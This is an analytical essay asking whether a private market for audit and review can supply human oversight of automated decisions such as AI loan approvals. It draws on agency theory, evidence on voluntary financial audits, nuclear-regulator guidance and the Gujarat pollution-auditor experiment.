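# Whether a private market for audit and review can supply human oversight of AI

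## The claim that oversight can be bought, and the shortage it answers

Human oversight of AI means that people check automated decisions and can correct the wrong ones. It depends on oversight capacity, which is the people, skills, access and time available for this work. Companies that automate decisions employ fewer of the people who used to make them, and some economists and management scholars argue that this depletes a shared stock of competence that no company has a reason to maintain. The market argument, made in reply, is that firms selling audit and review will supply enough oversight capacity to whoever needs it, so there is no shared stock to protect.

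Suppose a consumer lender employs a department of loan officers to read and decide applications. The lender installs a model that decides nearly every application by itself, and over the next year the lender dismisses the whole department, saving their salaries. Its managers know the model may go wrong, say by turning away sound borrowers from one region, or by misjudging everyone after interest rates move. If it does, they plan to hire an outside firm to examine it.

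The lender is invented, but parts of its story are real. Upstart, whose AI other lenders use, reports that it fully automates more than 90% of loans, with no human intervention on its side. According to a 2026 report in the Miami Herald, Wells Fargo uses software to write instant memos on potential borrowers' creditworthiness, and the bank has cut staff in every quarter of the past year without saying how many of the cuts were due to AI. But in American Banker's *Bankers say AI is not eating jobs, yet* (2026), only 3% of 206 bank executives said that AI had led to workforce reductions at their firms.

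### Two different shortages

One objection to the lender's plan is that it involves an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so does not affect its price. When the model wrongly refuses an applicant, the lender loses the interest on one loan, but the applicant may lose a house. A lender that weighs only its own losses will buy fewer checks than its applicants want, no matter how many skilled reviewers are available.

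Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model this choice for any company that hands work to AI agents. The company picks a verification budget $B$ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

$$C(B) + \ell\,(1-\tau)\,(1-s_v(B))\,L_a$$

Here $C(B)$ is spending on checks, $L_a$ is the amount of work the agents do, and $s_v(B)$ is the share of that work the checks cover. The term $\tau$, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the agents do what people intended. The product $(1-\tau)(1-s_v)L_a$ is the bad work that goes unchecked, and $\ell$ is what the company itself loses for each unit of it, through lawsuits, insurance premiums or lost reputation. If $\ell$ is zero, the second term of the sum is zero and the cheapest plan is to check as little as possible. The formula is the same whether the company pays employees or an outside firm to do the checking. This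 is a problem for the market argument, because few companies that lose nothing by their errors will buy reviews.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, simulate a related case in which a firm relies on an automated checker and must decide how much human checking skill to keep for when the checker fails. If the firm bears all the harm from missed errors, its people catch 50% of errors when the checker fails. If it bears 30% of the harm, they catch 23%. These percentages depend on the parameters chosen for the simulation and are not measurements of any real firm.

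The other objection concerns a common-pool resource, a stock that many can draw on and that shrinks if they take more than they replace, such as a fishery. Here the stock is the people who can judge a loan decision without help. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, 2026) describes how ordinary business decisions could deplete it. A company that cuts its entry-level jobs keeps all the savings, while every company that hires from the profession bears the loss of future experts. When the company needs judgment later, it recruits people whom others trained or hires consultants who learned the trade in the old way. Those people started in junior jobs five to twenty years earlier. Lovett estimates that cuts that began in 2023 would not show up as a shortage of experienced staff until some time between 2030 and 2045.

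Economists expected too little of this training long before AI. Gary Becker distinguished in 1964 between skills that are useful only to the present employer and skills that a worker can take anywhere, and an employer who pays for the portable kind may watch the trainee leave for a competitor. On Lovett's account, a good deal of training happened anyway because companies needed junior work done and people learned by doing it. Automation takes away the work and the learning together. Catalini and colleagues express the same thought as an equation for the growth of human experience, $S$:

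$$\dot S = \delta\,T_e^{\gamma}\,(T_m+\sigma T_{sim})^{1-\gamma} - d\,S$$

Experience grows with time in education, $T_e$, and time spent on routine work, $T_m$, and decays at the rate $d$. Education and practice are multiplied together, so if practice falls to zero, education adds no experience and the existing stock decays. The remedy is practice in simulation, $T_{sim}$, which adds more experience the closer the realism factor $\sigma$ is to 1.

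Lovett also calls the stock of expertise a public good, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others and that its provider cannot withhold it from people who do not pay. The label blurs a distinction on which the market argument depends. A published finding that a popular credit model is biased is close to a public good, but an hour of a reviewer's time can be sold, because two lenders cannot both have it and the reviewer can refuse anyone who does not pay. No company can reserve for itself the pool of trained people from which all of them hire, and the dispute is over whether selling reviewers' hours generates enough money and motive to replenish that pool. Lovett thinks not, writing that "no market mechanism exists to internalize commons maintenance costs across beneficiaries." Defenders of the market argument would say that review firms are that mechanism.

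There is some evidence that skill fades in individuals. Gan and Gan cite an observational study of colonoscopies performed without AI. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures before AI-assisted detection was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards, though differences in effort or patient mix could explain part of the drop. The evidence for whole professions is much thinner, and Lovett states explicitly that depletion is a theoretical prediction that nobody has yet observed. The prediction also assumes that AI systems will continue to need human checks.

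The externality and the shrinking pool of reviewers can occur separately, and fixing one may not help with the other. A law that made lenders pay for every wrongful refusal would address the externality, but it wouldn't train any reviewers. In the short run it might worsen the shortage, since every lender would be bidding for the same experienced people. A subsidy for trainees would enlarge the pool but give lenders no new reason to hire from it.

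### What the lender would be buying

Assurance services, such as certification, inspection and product testing, give others grounds for trusting a claim. An audit is the kind of assurance in which an outside party examines a company's claims or systems against stated criteria and issues a report.

*Three party relationship*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), describes the three parties to assurance. In the loan case, the lender is the "responsible party", which answers for the thing under examination. The auditor is the "practitioner", who examines it, and the "users" who rely on the result include readers such as a regulator or the investors who buy the lender's loans. A companion page, ICAEW's *The five elements*, adds that the work counts as assurance only if at least one intended reader is someone other than the company under examination.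 If the lender commissions a review only for its own managers, it has bought advice. However good that advice is, a refused applicant cannot rely on it, because it was not meant for anyone outside the company.

The company or the readers may hire the auditor, and sometimes both do. Under the client-pays arrangement, the company chooses and pays its own auditor. Readers often have no part in the transaction, as when a company posts the report on its website. ICAEW advises auditors to take such work only if they can identify a typical reader, because otherwise they cannot tell which criteria are suitable. Loan applicants fit this structure badly because they are numerous and unconnected, and few would gain enough from an audit to commission one.

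### The case for leaving it to the market

The general argument is older than the current concern with AI. Klein (2001), in *The demand for and supply of assurance*, begins with a simple game between a person deciding whether to trust and a person making a promise. If she declines, both get 0. If she trusts him and he keeps his word, both get 1. If he cheats, she gets −1 and he gets some amount $W$. Whenever she suspects that $W$ is greater than 1, she declines, and both miss a possible gain. Either of them would therefore pay someone to settle the doubt. Klein, an economist, argues that this demand creates sellers, just as demand for bread creates bakers.

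One objection is that information is easy to copy, so readers will wait for someone else to pay for it. Klein answers that the maker of the promise then pays instead. Electronics manufacturers hire Underwriters Laboratories to test their products and grant its mark, and a manufacturer with a good product is happy for the result to spread for free. The tester stays honest because it would lose so much if its reputation suffered. In this account, having the client pay solves a free-rider problem, which critics overlook when they treat the arrangement as a plain mistake. Klein was writing about consumer goods and credit, and he went further than most, concluding that governments should repeal their quality and safety restrictions.

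Earlier forms of private inspection give the argument some support. Insurers and merchants in eighteenth-century London set up a register grading the condition of merchant ships, and classification societies still survey ships today. Underwriters Laboratories dates from 1894. In an abstract reproduced in *Private Legal Enforcement in Global Commerce* (2007), Margaret Blair, Cynthia Williams and Li-Wen Lin described private codes, standards and compliance checks spreading through world trade and possibly substituting for public regulation, especially where courts are weak.

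Division of labour further strengthens the case for the lender to buy review from outside. A single lender may need a thorough examination of its model too seldom to keep a specialist busy. An outside firm can build its test data and tools once and spread the cost over all its clients, and its reviewers see many models fail, whereas the lender's own staff would see only one. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* raises the concern that people lose the competence to oversee a system when it takes over the work that kept them competent, but a review firm's employees stay in practice because they examine models for a living.

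In Lovett's account, people can learn to spot malformed outputs by working with AI, but catching a plausible mistake takes knowledge that comes from having done the underlying work. A well-practised reviewer who has never decided a loan might still miss what an experienced loan officer would notice. How far this holds probably varies a good deal between occupations.

Gan and Gan accept that outside help can replace an in-house reserve if it arrives before the next decision that matters. Their arithmetic illustrates how delay increases the reserve needed. Suppose an organisation needs a capability of 1 at all times, loses 10% of what it has each period, and can expect no new capacity to take effect until four periods after its checker fails. It has four decisions to cover, so it must start with $1/0.9^3$, or about 1.372. If a competent outside reviewer were available the same day, it could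 hold little or no reserve. The lender's plan is sound if such a reviewer exists and is free when needed.

### Five premises

Most of those who favour private oversight of AI want less than Klein does. Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, come fairly close to him. They defend voluntary standards, developed through open private processes, as the most promising "second-best" way to govern AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call for an ecosystem of private auditors for the leading AI developers, and Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes private certifiers that the state authorises and oversees. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, before attacking the practice of developers paying their own verifiers, summarises the usual arguments for private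 verifiers, which are that they are closer to the technology than any agency and that competition disciplines them. Hadfield and Freedman also want competing verifiers, but they say in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that markets cannot do the job alone. They note that insurers cannot price AI risk until governments settle who is liable for it.

None of these writers sets out the whole market argument, so this report assembles it from the parts they give. It has five premises, all of which must hold for the lender's plan to work for everyone it affects.

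1. Oversight is something companies can buy, and those who need it will pay for enough. This premise has to deal with the externality, since the applicants who most need someone to check the model have no say over the lender's budget.

2. Sellers report honestly. Klein rests this on reputation. Barnett (2011), in *Intermediaries Revisited*, disputes the common assumption that certifiers profit from accuracy, arguing that the barriers which keep competitors out of certification both support accurate reporting and undermine it.

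3. Sellers are good enough to find what is wrong. An auditor with poor tests, or too little access to the model, can report in perfect good faith that all is well.

4. Supply grows with demand. The shared stock of skill comes in here. When fees rise, review firms have to train new people, because outbidding one another for those who learned the work before automation adds nobody to the pool. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) describes the opposite course, in which fewer juniors gain deep experience, the pool of evaluators contracts and each check costs more.

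5. The market survives the failure of a seller. A lender without reviewers of its own has nothing to fall back on if its outside firm collapses, and that firm's other clients would be looking for a replacement in the same week.

The premises also depend on one another. A careless or dishonest auditor loses reputation only if somebody else can recognise a bad audit, and the people who can do that come from the same pool as the auditors. If the pool shrinks, clients pay more for each review and find it harder to tell whether the review was any good.

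## Which kinds of oversight companies will pay for

Companies bought audits long before any law required them, and many still do where audits are optional. This is the best evidence for the first premise of the market argument, that those who need oversight will pay for enough of it. Nearly all of this evidence comes from financial auditing, where investors and lenders want the audits and can withhold their money until they get them.

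### Why managers pay someone to check them

Jensen and Meckling (1976) consider an owner who runs his company and sells part of it. The more shares he sells, the less it costs him to spend company money on his own comforts, so he will spend more. Buyers foresee this and offer less for the shares. The owner therefore bears the cost of his expected misconduct when he sells, and he gains if he can give buyers a reason not to expect it.

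Suppose the company is worth 10 million if nobody wastes its money, and the owner sells half. Buyers expect him to spend 1 million of its money on comforts that are worth only 600,000 to him, so they value the company at 9 million and pay 4.5 million for their half. Counting the half he keeps and the comforts, the owner ends up with 9.6 million. If he instead commits to an audit that costs 100,000 and stops the spending, the company is worth 9.9 million and he ends up with 9.9 million, which is 300,000 more than he would have without the audit.

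Jensen and Meckling write the value of the company as

$$V = \bar V - F(M,\alpha) - M$$

where $\bar V$ is its value without waste, $M$ is spending on monitoring, $\alpha$ is the share the owner keeps, and $F$ is what he can still spend on himself. More monitoring reduces $F$, but each extra unit reduces it by less, so at some point the owner stops buying. They count the promise of audited accounts among "bonding costs", the money an owner spends to guarantee his own conduct. In their model it makes no difference whether the owner or the investors pay the auditor, because the cost comes out of the share price and the owner bears it in either case. Like Klein's free-rider argument, this gives client-pays a respectable origin.

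This argument depends on the owner wanting something from the people he might harm. An investor who expects to lose money can offer less for the shares, but a loan applicant who expects an unfair refusal has no price to lower.

### Audits that no law required

Watts and Zimmerman (1983), in *Agency Problems, Auditing, and the Theory of the Firm*, used qualitative evidence to look for this motive in history, from the English merchant guilds of the eleventh century to the founding of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934. Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues (2021), in *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act*, measured how common audits were in the last few decades of that period by searching the old annual reports of 1,528 US public companies for auditors' statements. The share of companies with an audit rose from less than 30% in 1900 to about 80% in 1933,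 the year before the SEC began to require audits. Bourveau and colleagues consider this consistent with George Benston's earlier counts for the New York Stock Exchange, which covered 333 companies in 1926 and 508 in 1934.

The SEC's mandate then had a fairly small effect. After allowing for the long upward trend, Bourveau and colleagues estimate that it raised the share of companies with audits by about 4 to 6 percentage points. Their comparisons with companies outside the mandate give at most 8 points, and the difference is not statistically significant. Companies that the law required to get audits saw no significant gain in market value or ease of trading compared with companies that already had audits.

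Some of the 80% were following a private rule. Since April 1932, the New York Stock Exchange, where 56% of the sample was listed, had been asking companies that listed there to commit to annual audits. The companies that never bought an audit were substantially larger and more profitable than the rest, their shares were harder to trade, and they were more likely to pay dividends. Bourveau and colleagues suggest that these companies' investors wanted income and had little interest in trading. Such companies could probably do without an audit because they had less need to reassure strangers.

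For smaller companies, the outsider who needs reassurance is usually a bank. *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing* (Minnis, 2011) studied privately held US companies, most of which have no legal duty to get an audit. Minnis's earlier dissertation of the same title (2010) used 26,005 annual observations from a database that accountants and banks fill in, about three-quarters of them from companies without an audit. He estimated each company's interest rate by dividing its interest expense by its average debt, and found that companies with audits paid 0.64 percentage points less than those without. A later version put the gap at 0.69 points, according to *Discussion of The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing* (Cassar, 2011). That would save a company \$6,900 a year on a \$1 million loan.

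Companies that choose audits may already be safer borrowers. Minnis tried to correct for this by using differences in state regulation, such as accountant licensing rules, that affect how readily companies get audits but should not directly affect loan rates. He also compared audited companies with similar unaudited ones. Cassar was not fully persuaded, noting that the data leave out some loan terms and traits of the business owner, and he doubted the state-regulation method. Besides audits, lenders learn about borrowers from tax returns, credit scores and long acquaintance.

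Earlier studies of whether audits lower interest rates had mixed results. Cassar cites a study of 212 US credit agreements that found lower rates for companies with auditors, and a study of a representative sample of 1,481 US companies that found no association. In a Korean sample, rates fell when companies went from having no audit to having one, which is harder to attribute to differences between audited and unaudited companies. Audits probably lower rates for some borrowers, but the usual size of the discount is uncertain.

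A change in British law allowed a cleaner test. In *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits*, Lennox and Pittman followed private companies that had to have audits until the government made them optional. Clive Lennox reports in *Voluntary Versus Mandatory Audits*, an ISCA article for accountants in Singapore, that 3,440 of 5,139 companies (67%) kept the audit in 2004, the first year they had the choice, and 1,699 dropped it.

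The companies that kept the audit saw their credit ratings improve, although they had just as much auditing as the year before. Lennox and Pittman explain that lenders learned something from the choice, because they cannot tell which companies would want an audit when every company must have one. Ratings fell for the companies that dropped the audit, since they had less assurance and also sent a worse signal. So part of what a company buys with a voluntary audit is a reputation for being willing to undergo one, and it can gain that reputation even if the auditor finds nothing.

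Lennox accepts that audits can be public goods, since banks and potential shareholders use them without paying, and that voluntary buyers may therefore buy too few. He argues that this problem disappears when few people benefit without contributing. That is believable for a small family company with one bank, but much less so for a consumer lender with thousands of applicants.

The lender's incentives also depend on which mistake its model makes. If the model approves people who then default, the lender and the investors who buy its loans lose money, so they have good reason to pay for a review that looks for this mistake. If the model refuses people who would have repaid, the investors see no loss. An audit that the lender buys to please investors may therefore examine defaults carefully but barely check refusals.

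### Perfect auditors and too few hours

Suppose that every difficulty raised by the other four premises has gone away. Auditors are honest and skilled, and any number of them are available at 200 an hour. A company's model will cause an expected harm of 1,000,000 if nobody reviews it. After $h$ hours of review, the expected harm is

$$1{,}000{,}000\,e^{-h/100}$$

The first 100 hours remove about 632,000 of harm and the next 100 remove about 233,000, since the easy faults come to light early.

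Let $s$ be the share of the harm that the company itself bears, which does the same job as $\ell$ in the formula of Catalini and colleagues. The company chooses $h$ to make its own total cost as small as possible:

$$s\cdot 1{,}000{,}000\,e^{-h/100} + 200h$$

It keeps buying until one more hour saves it exactly what the hour costs. The saving from an extra hour is the rate at which the first term falls, so the company stops when

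$$10{,}000\,s\,e^{-h/100} = 200, \quad\text{which gives}\quad h = 100\ln(50s)$$

A company that bears all the harm ($s = 1$) buys $100\ln 50 \approx 391$ hours and leaves one-fiftieth of the original harm (20,000). A company that bears a fifth of the harm buys $100\ln 10 \approx 230$ hours and leaves a tenth (100,000).

| Share of harm the company bears | Hours it buys | Harm that remains | Fees plus remaining harm |
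|---|---|---|---|
| All | 391 | 20,000 | 98,200 |
| Half | 322 | 40,000 | 104,400 |
| A fifth | 230 | 100,000 | 146,100 |
| A tenth | 161 | 200,000 | 232,200 |
| 2% or less | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

A company that bears a fifth of the losses has no financial reason to increase review to 391 hours. The extra hours would cost it another 32,200 in fees and save it only 16,000. They would save other people 64,000, but those people have no part in the decision.

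Competition, better tools and more auditors might make review cheaper. That would reduce the harm, but it would not narrow the gap between the two companies as long as both buy some review. If the fee halves to 100 an hour, each company buys about 69 more hours, and the harm it leaves behind is cut in half. But the company that bears a fifth of the harm still buys 161 fewer hours than the one that bears all of it, because the gap is $100\ln(1/s)$ hours, which does not depend on the fee.

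Nobody knows how harm falls with each hour of review for a real model. Some faults appear in the first hour and others only in the three-hundredth, and a company can also reduce harm by using its model less. The exact numbers therefore mean little, but the direction of the result holds whenever extra review keeps reducing harm and the company bears only part of that harm.

### Liability, insurance and legal mandates

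Liability raises $s$. If courts reliably made the company pay for all the harm it caused, it would buy 391 hours without a regulator having to work out the number. This remedy is the most attractive to anyone who likes the market argument, because the company can still decide how to check its model.

In practice, companies do not pay for some of the harm they cause, because people who do not know that a model wronged them do not sue. If only one in five wrongly refused applicants finds out and wins compensation, the company pays for a fifth of the harm, even though it is legally liable for all of it. A court could in principle make up for this by awarding five times the damages.

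A company also cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose the expected harm of 1,000,000 comes from a one-in-ten chance of a disaster costing 10 million. A company with assets of 2 million can lose only that much, so its expected loss is 200,000, again a fifth of the expected harm. Jensen and Meckling describe the same incentive in an owner who has put \$10,000 into a company and wants to borrow \$100 million. He would favour long-shot investments, because he keeps most of the gains if they succeed and the creditors bear most of the losses if they fail. Creditors who see this refuse to lend, but people whom a faulty model might injure usually have no chance to refuse.

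Compulsory insurance can deal with the shortage of assets. If the law makes the company insure the full 10 million, the insurer bears the whole loss. If the insurer bases the premium on the amount of review, each extra hour lowers the premium by as much as it lowers the expected harm, and the company buys 391 hours. With a flat premium, review would save the company nothing, so it would buy none. The insurer might also make an audit a condition of cover, or commission one itself.

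An insurance policy also covers only what the law makes the company owe. If the company is legally liable for a fifth of the harm, it will buy the same 230 hours as before, even with a perfectly priced policy. Insurers can therefore create demand for oversight only after somebody settles how much companies are liable for. Hadfield and Freedman also saw unsettled liability as the obstacle to pricing AI risk.

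Lawmakers can also make auditors liable, but this may change what auditors are willing to sell. In the United States, the court case *Ultramares v. Touche* and then the Securities Act of 1933 exposed auditors to more lawsuits from investors who had never hired them. Bourveau and colleagues found that audit statements grew about 50% longer around this time. Auditors also stopped vouching for a company's financial position and began giving an opinion on whether its accounts followed accepted accounting principles. The change started before the 1933 Act and was partly caused by a private campaign to standardise accounts, but auditors had an obvious reason to promise less once more people could sue them.

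A legal mandate can make companies buy review whatever their incentives. In the model, a company required to buy 391 hours buys 391 hours. But a law that requires only "an audit" doesn't change what a company does if it already buys 230 hours, and most US public companies were in roughly that position when the SEC's mandate arrived. The regulator therefore has to specify how much review it wants, and it will probably get the number wrong. Setting the number too high can still be better than letting the company choose. At 600 hours, fees plus remaining harm come to about 122,500, compared with 146,100 when the company bears a fifth of the harm and chooses for itself.

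It is harder to make a reluctant buyer want a good audit. In 2003, when all the British companies in Lennox's data still had to be audited, those that dropped the audit a year later paid £4,270 for it on average, and those that kept it paid £5,680. The difference remained after he allowed for the size of the company and of the audit firm. He concludes that the companies that later opted out had been keeping the cost of the audit as low as they could.

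### What a contract can deliver

Companies that automate decisions need several kinds of oversight, and some are easier to sell than others. A periodic report is the easiest to sell because buyer and seller can agree on its scope, price and delivery date, and the seller can prepare it without disrupting the client's business.

A company can also hire an outside firm to review decisions as they are made, but the cost rises with the number of decisions. If the lender has the firm read every application before the model's answer goes out, it is again paying for a loan department, plus the firm's profit. Reading a sample is cheaper, but some wrong refusals will reach applicants before anyone has checked them.

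A private market is even less likely to supply reviewers who can stop the model. The lender could write that power into the contract, but a halt would cost it money at once, while much of the benefit would go to applicants. Its reasons to grant the power are therefore as weak as its reasons to buy the last 161 hours of review. The lender could also take the power back by ending the contract. The reviewer may not want the power either, because the lender could sue if a halted model turned out to be sound. Both sides will often prefer a report that only makes recommendations.

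The client must also be able to commission a review, understand it and act on it. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has dealt with this problem for longer than anyone in AI. A company with a nuclear site licence may contract out much of its work, but it cannot delegate its responsibility for safety. Under ONR's guidance for inspectors, *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), the company must also remain an "intelligent customer" for whatever it buys. It has to know where and when work is needed, specify the work, set suitable standards, supervise it, and judge the result before accepting it.

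ONR illustrates this with the safety case, the documented argument that a plant is safe. A licence holder can hire contractors to write one, but it must be able to tell whether they are qualified, their method is appropriate, and they have used the right data and assumptions. It must understand the limits of their analysis and challenge it where necessary, and it should be able to lead the presentation of the argument to the regulator. ONR does not require the company to be able to do the detailed analysis itself.

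Our lender would have trouble meeting this standard. Suppose that a few months after the lender dismisses its loan officers, its model starts rejecting sound borrowers from one region. Somebody at the lender has to at least suspect a problem before anyone calls the outside firm. Somebody also has to tell the reviewers what to test, and later decide whether their explanation makes sense and what to change. An outside firm can advise on each of these steps, but somebody at the lender still has to judge the advice.

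ONR partly accepts that companies can buy this competence too. It regards direct employment as generally the most secure source, but it lets "embedded contractors" count towards the capability that a licence holder must keep inside its own organisation. These contractors go through the company's own training and competence checks and work under its arrangements, with no more supervision than an employee would need. The company may also borrow staff from its parent, provided they cannot leave without arrangements to preserve the capability. A company can therefore buy competence, but the contract has to make the seller's people very nearly its own staff, which includes paying them in quiet years.

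ONR also wants licence holders to plan for a contractor leaving. They are supposed to consider how scarce the contractor's skills are, how much the work depends on knowledge of the site, and whether they could find a qualified replacement. The lender would have to consider the same things about its review firm.

To support its position, ONR says that decisions about using and managing contractors contributed directly to events and near misses. Its examples include the construction of the Flamanville and Olkiluoto nuclear plants, the Buncefield oil depot fire of 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010. ONR does not estimate how much of the blame belongs to contracting. These cases make it credible that companies with too little in-house competence can buy bad work, but they don't show how often this happens.

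Minnis, however, found that audits helped smaller companies more, both by lowering their loan rates and by making their accounts better predictors of future cash flow. He took this to mean that an outside auditor can make up for accounting skill the client lacks. Cassar questioned this interpretation because small companies differ from large ones in many other ways. If Minnis is right, a client can benefit from a review it could not have designed. But financial auditors work to established accounting principles, so the client does not have to decide what sound accounts look like. When the criteria for a review are less settled, the client has to decide more of them itself.

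Under the ONR standard, the lender could let most of its loan officers go and outsource the heavy analysis. But it would have to keep a few people who can still judge an application unaided, and keep them in practice. Nuclear operators keep such people partly because their licences require it, but the lender has no such licence condition.

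## Whether an auditor paid by its client reports what it finds

A credence good is one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. A driver who pays for a new gearbox knows that the car runs again, but may never learn whether the old one only needed a cheap repair. Medical and legal advice are often credence goods too. In these cases the buyer at least wants the truth, but knows less than the seller.

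Audit is an unusual credence good because one party pays for it and another relies on it. The reader can't judge the quality of the audit from a clean report, which looks the same whether the auditor spent a month on the accounts or signed them unread. The client often knows the accounts better than the auditor does. If something is wrong with them, the client may prefer an auditor who overlooks it, while the reader wants the problem found.

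The client and the reader of an audit sometimes want the same thing. The owner in Jensen and Meckling's account wants a strict auditor when he sells his shares, but his preference can change once the auditor has found a problem. The second premise of the market argument, that sellers of audits report honestly, concerns what the auditor does at that point.

### What the auditor stands to lose

Klein's answer was that a dishonest certifier would lose its reputation. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) worked out a more precise version for auditing twenty years earlier. The first audit of a new client is expensive because the staff have to learn the company's books. A competitor would have to repeat that work, so the existing auditor can charge somewhat more than its costs in later years. The client can therefore put pressure on the auditor by threatening to leave, which would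 end those profits. But the auditor earns similar profits from its other clients, and many of them may leave if it gets caught hiding a problem.

Suppose an auditor finds that a client has overstated its earnings. It expects 16 million in future profit from this client, who will leave if the auditor reports the problem. If it stays silent and someone finds out, it will lose 200 million in other business and lawsuits. With a probability $p$ of being caught, silence costs $200p$ million on average, so silence pays whenever

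$$200p < 16, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < 8\%$$

If an auditor has a 5% chance of being caught hiding a finding, staying silent has an expected cost of 10 million, while reporting costs 16 million, so a purely self-interested auditor stays silent. If the chance is 10%, the expected cost of silence rises to 20 million, and the auditor reports.

DeAngelo concluded that large audit firms should be more independent, because they have more to lose. A small firm with only 40 million at stake would stay silent unless the chance of being caught was above 40%. The client may also not carry out its threat to leave. If there is only an even chance that it will, reporting costs the large firm 8 million on average, and the chance of being caught only has to exceed 4% for the firm to be better off reporting.

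The auditor in this example is a firm, but a particular partner usually makes the decision. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, point out that a partner's career may depend heavily on one account even when the firm's survival does not. Suppose a partner would lose 3 million in income if the client left and 10 million if she were caught concealing what she found. She gains by staying silent if the chance of being caught is below 30%, although her firm would want her to report if it is above 8%. The firm can narrow this gap by supervising its partners, if its leaders are willing to lose clients.

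Politics partly determines the size of the penalty. Moore and colleagues note that a US law of 1995, which the accounting industry had generously supported, made auditors in securities fraud cases liable only for their own share of the loss. Before that, they had been jointly liable for all of it. In the example, this would be like cutting the 200 million, so an auditor would need to face a higher chance of being caught before it reports.

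Researchers have had mixed results when testing whether large audit firms behave better. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) examined whether an office of an audit firm goes easy on its biggest clients. Among companies that might be in distress, larger clients were more likely to receive a warning about their survival, and larger clients in general had less room to adjust their reported earnings. The paper attributes this to auditors protecting their reputations. Moore and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found the size of the audit firm had no effect, and they call the research inconclusive.

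The chance that an auditor is caught also depends on the kind of mistake. Defaults that our lender's auditor failed to foresee will show up in the lender's books within a year or two, but wrongly refused applicants never get a loan, so they cannot prove the auditor wrong by repaying it. A statistical study might reveal the wrongful refusals, but somebody has to get the data and pay for the study. The auditor's reputation therefore gives it the least incentive to be accurate about refusals, which the lender already has little reason to have checked.

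### Polluting factories in Gujarat

Comparisons of large and small audit firms cannot show how auditors would behave if clients stopped choosing and paying them, but a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides much more direct evidence. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the terms of environmental audits for half of a group of industrial plants.

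The High Court of Gujarat had introduced these audits in 1996. A plant hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules included several safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certificate. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees (\$480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

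The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned half of a provisional list to the treatment group, then removed plants that turned out to be exempt from audits, which left 233 treatment plants and 240 control plants. The control plants kept hiring their own auditors. The researchers made four changes for the treatment plants.

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
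- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year, which was enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- They sent engineering colleges to measure again, unannounced, at a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The typical repeat visit took place ten days after the auditor's.
- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

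Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some of the control plants, whose auditors had not known this could happen. About 56% of the new readings were within the legal limits. The auditors had reported nearly 85% as within the limits, so about 29% of all readings were falsely reported as legal. For soot and dust from boilers, the auditors reported that only 7% of control plants exceeded the limit, but the colleges found that 59% did.

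The auditors tended to report readings just under the limit, presumably because a plant that narrowly passes attracts less attention than one with suspiciously low readings. The table gives the share of soot and dust readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Colleges' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose their auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

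Across all pollutants, the changes reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked for both groups of plants at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was legal when they worked under the new terms, so better auditors joining the treatment group cannot explain the result.

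The treatment plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations below those of the control plants, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. This fits the way the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times over. A few extremely dirty control plants also account for part of the average effect. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

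Because the treatment plants got random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the repeat measurements together, the experiment cannot separate their effects. The bonus for accuracy came a year later, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Reported pollution at treatment plants rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began, and Duflo and colleagues think the bonus had an effect of its own, though they note that this evidence is not experimental. Repeat visits may also have had their own effect, since auditors at control plants became more accurate after the colleges had recently visited one of their clients.

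Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even if some of their measurements were repeated. If the researchers had raised fees without checking the auditors' work, auditors could have kept the extra money or passed some of it back to the plant. This reasoning is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The Gujarat results therefore can't show whether random rechecks are enough when the client still picks the auditor, which would be especially useful to know when applying them to AI audits.

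Reputation also had little chance to keep auditors honest in this market. The regulator thought the audits were unreliable and hardly read them, so a false report carried almost no risk, and $p$ in the earlier calculation was close to zero. Big accounting firms differ because they have famous names and investors can sue them, and Duflo and colleagues accept that a market with a few large sellers may give better incentives. Even in Gujarat, a companion study of theirs found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more.

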